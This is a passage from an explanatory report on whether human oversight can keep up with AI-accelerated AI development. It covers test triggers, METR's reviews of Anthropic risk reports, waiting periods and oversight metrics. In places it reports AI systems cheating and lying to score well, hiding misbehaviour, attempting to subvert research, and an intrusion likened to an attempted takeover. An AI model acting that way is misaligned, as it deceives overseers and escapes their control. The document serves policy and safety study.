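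The four researchers concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping to build them. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a wide plausible range, from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is based on well-specified tests, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to score. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

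According to The National Law Review, one leading developer reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code added to its code base by May 2026 and led 26% of its internal research and development tasks by August. The 26% matches a figure for Claude in the criticism Amodei was answering. These figures don't measure how carefully people checked AI's work.

Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. The speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In a separate study, models chose a better next research step than a person had in 64% of 129 cases, but Anthropic had selected the cases because the person's choice left room for improvement.

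Testing methods are also reaching their limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without writing new tasks.

### Tests triggered by compute or by the calendar

The simplest way to tie AI development to oversight is to retest a model after it has changed by a set amount. The early safety frameworks of the three largest American developers measured this change in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. A method that is twice as efficient counts as doubling the compute.

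| Developer | Early rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 4× in effective compute and every three months (2023) | Tests at release, plus a risk report every three to six months (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Every 6×, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular testing, with no fixed multiple (2025) |
| OpenAI | Every 2×, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Tests before major releases, with more automated tests (2025) |

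If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and the trigger is a factor of *k*, the months between tests are

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. OpenAI's old 2× rule would have required a test every 3.6 months, Anthropic's 4× rule every 7.2 months and DeepMind's 6× rule every 9.3 months. Doubling the pace of development would halve all three intervals. The 2× rule would then require a test every 1.8 months, or about 8 weeks, so an 11-week investigation like METR's would still be running when the next test was due.

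Unlike a calendar, a compute trigger therefore makes testing more frequent when development speeds up. But it misses changes that need little training, such as better tools or new standing instructions, which a calendar catches eventually. Using both, as Anthropic and DeepMind first proposed, covers more than either alone. The early policies also called for a safety buffer, so that a test would give a warning some way before the model becomes dangerous, in case it reaches that point between tests.

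Testing can slow AI development only if bad results have consequences. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' policies and finds that all set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. But critics say version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. The company must still collect and publish information, but it has more freedom to decide how to respond to it.

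### Staged release and planned changes

A developer can also release a model to a few users first. Anthropic did this with its Mythos-class models, which are good at finding security holes in software. It gave selected partners access for defensive work, and Amodei says many companies secured their systems before the general release in June.

Staged release gives the outside world time to prepare, but it doesn't necessarily slow the developer. A company can withhold a model from the public while its own staff use it to build the next one. Overseers who are concerned about this need a limit on internal use too.

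An AI medical device that reads scans may need frequent updates, and a full regulatory review of each would take too long. In the United States, a company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

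In the earlier example of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the plan might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still detects 95% of bleeds and raises no more false alarms than before. If the company wanted the program to look for tumours too, it would probably have to apply again.

The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and covered in the original assessment do not require a new one.

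These rules let overseers focus on unexpected changes, but they work only if someone can list the planned changes and say what would count as failure. That is feasible for a program with one task but harder for a general-purpose model, which has countless uses and whose planned changes can interact, as they did in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The National Law Review suggests a rule that doesn't require predicting results. A company would need documented human approval before letting a model modify itself or build its successor. It would also name a senior person responsible for the system, with the authority to pause it, as American broker-dealers already do for their trading software. This would settle who decides, though that person would still need time to understand the change.

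### What METR's reviews show about periodic reports

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances. METR has reviewed parts of two of these reports.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had drawn on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. By the time METR published its review on 8 May, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of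 "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's report nor the review applies to that model.

Anthropic's next report, published in August, claimed that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. METR assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker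 than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe this review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing. The review therefore shows that an outsider can find important weaknesses by reading a company's argument closely, but it was not an independent inspection of the models.

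METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion may not hold for later models. If a model is safe because it lacks some ability, a later version that gains that ability may not be safe. The faster models improve, the sooner even an accurate report goes out of date.

A second review of the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took longer to appear and came out on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July. If models were improving at twice the earlier rate, they changed as much in those 113 days as they would previously have changed in 226.

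Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company over a longer period, could shorten the delay. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access much like an employee's. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes this in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, but he expects six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

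### Proposals to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack other systems, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

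*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The last would require developers to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

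Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable models. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though it may lengthen this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much a waiting period for each new AI model would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). A 60-day wait would delay it by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

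The delay is short because researchers continue to work with the previous model while they wait. A simplified calculation, which is not the one they used, shows the effect. If the wait lasts *w* days, and research runs at speed *s*<sub>old</sub> with the previous model and *s*<sub>new</sub> with the new one, then

$$\text{delay} = w \times \left(1 - \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

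If the new model would double the speed of research, a 60-day wait sets research back by only 30 days. If it would raise the speed by a quarter, the wait sets research back by 12 days. The wait delays research most when the model would speed it up most, which is also when a delay matters most.

Even a short wait could help overseers by giving them a chance to test a model before it influences its successors. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that superintelligence might be six model generations away, in which case the waits would total 84 days. He wants development to stop altogether.

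The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to block dangerous models. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it were enacted in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. A limit on growth would also need an agreed measure of capability, and companies could keep their scores on that measure from rising as fast as their models improved.

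That could be too late, by Paul Christiano's estimate. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings. Speaking for himself in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he said there was a high risk that AI systems would take control from people within three years, and a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months.

He argues that training rewards models for high scores, and that models have increasingly learned to cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He also expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, which would produce very large numbers of agents that are better than people at almost everything. He thinks the intrusion at Hugging Face closely resembled an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for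 complete control.

Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now and stay slower until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply when it matters most. This is a reason to slow down even if current models are fairly safe, because a company that waits for an emergency may be unable to stop.

He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He acknowledges that he has no quantitative model and that any figure is a subjective opinion. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could accept much of his account of how models behave and still reject his conclusion.

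### Benefits, rivals and wasted time

Slowing AI could delay its benefits. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose AI leads to a treatment that saves 300,000 lives a year. If a slowdown delays the treatment by 126 days, about 100,000 more people die. But a slowdown doesn't have to delay every use of AI equally. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only research on making future models more capable, so scientists could use the new model for medicine during the wait.

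Competitors may not slow down. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that requiring approval would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Fortune (2026) quotes him alongside a reply that San Francisco's restaurants face plenty of regulation and still compete, but those restaurants don't compete with a foreign rival. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to agree.

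In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. OpenAI has since announced its pause, and Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, so companies will sometimes slow down without waiting for everyone. But these are short delays by companies near the front, and they don't show that the whole industry would accept a long one. The leaders of the main American companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, but according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it is voluntary and deals mainly with measures such as safety audits.

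Companies might also use the extra time to make AI more capable. While they wait, they can design the next model, buy more chips and prepare experiments to run on the day the wait ends. Anthropic's use of its six-week delay is more encouraging. It says it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. But it has not published a breakdown of how all its researchers spent the time, and security fixes are easier to demonstrate than a better understanding of a model.

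The objection most relevant to oversight is that a slowdown could also delay the AI that would help overseers. Chan and colleagues expect that automated research could produce better and cheaper oversight tools. If so, part of the gap between the oversight a project needs and what it gets might close faster without a slowdown.

Whether tools that make oversight more productive can meet the demand for it depends on how far short a project is at the start. If a project needs 100 hours of careful checking a week and gets 80, and AI then doubles the need to 200, the tools would have to make oversight 2.5 times as productive. Chan and colleagues also think safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety progress is harder to measure when models may hide their misbehaviour.

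Developers could slow capability research and still use their newest models to build monitors and search for faults, as Anthropic's waiting rule allows. But the two kinds of work overlap. For instance, a tool that finds bugs in training code helps with both.

### Slower, in smaller steps, or with stops

People who call for a slower pace may want development to take longer overall, proceed in smaller steps, or stop at fixed points for testing. Suppose a developer's models gain 12 points a year on some scale of capability, in three releases of 4 points each, and one tester needs a month to examine each version properly.

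| | Gain per version | Time between versions | Tester's time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 4 points | 4 months | 25% |
| Half the average speed | 4 points | 8 months | 12.5% |
| Smaller steps, same average speed | 1 point | 1 month | 100% |
| A one-month stop after each version | 4 points | 5 months | 20% |

Halving the average speed of development gives testers more time with each version and governments and the public longer to respond. But each version is still a large jump from the last, and nothing makes the developer use the extra time for testing. The SAFE AI Act's limit on the growth of capabilities would work mainly by lowering the average speed.

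Smaller steps make surprises smaller and their causes easier to find, because less changes between versions. But testing them takes all of the tester's time, and the tester would fall behind if the steps were any smaller. Smaller steps also increase the risk of slow change blindness, because each version looks much like the one before.

A stop gives the tester a model that doesn't change during testing and a chance to object before anyone relies on it. In the example, it lowers the average speed only from 12 points a year to 9.6. Real waiting periods don't stop development completely, since the developer continues to work with the previous model. Resuming also has to depend on the test results, because if the developer resumes after a month whatever the tester finds, the tester gains information but has no control over the decision.

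Delaying AI development until oversight catches up requires an agreed standard for when to resume, and there isn't one for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, which leaves the company to judge its own work.

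### How to tell whether the gap is widening

Measurements of the oversight gap would help people decide how much slowing is necessary. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research, and six of them are particularly useful for this:

| Metric | Possible sign of a widening gap | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | More defects get past review | Some defects surface much later |
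| Planted sabotage that oversight catches | A smaller share caught | Staged attempts may not resemble real ones |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on review for each piece of AI work | Time spent does not show attention |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | More attempts, or more serious ones | Attempts that nobody detects go uncounted |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | A larger part, with no more oversight | Staff may understate it |
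| Actions AI may take without approval | A longer list | It shows what AI may do, not what it does |

Defect counts measure the gap most directly, as long as the company separates work by how much review it had. Suppose an audit finds defects in 1% of the changes that people reviewed and 3% of those they did not. If people review 90% of changes, the overall rate is 1.2%. If they review only 60%, it rises to 1.8%, although the AI is no more error-prone than before. The company could fix this by restoring the reviews. If the rate among reviewed changes rose from 1% to 2% instead, the AI might be making more mistakes or the reviewers might be catching fewer. Planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch would help to show which.

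No single metric is enough to show a problem. An increase in reported attempts at subversion might mean that models are behaving worse or that monitors have improved. The evidence is much stronger if AI takes on more high-stakes decisions while more of its work turns out to be defective.

Companies may be reluctant to publish the most useful figures. Chan and colleagues rate test scores for AI research ability as the least sensitive, and companies already publish many of them, but these scores measure what AI can do rather than whether anyone is checking it. The researchers rate defects and subversion attempts as moderately to highly sensitive, and AI's part in major decisions as highly sensitive. They therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps combining figures across the industry. The metrics they suggest starting with include subversion attempts and high-stakes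 decisions but not defects, which they expect to take companies the most effort to collect.
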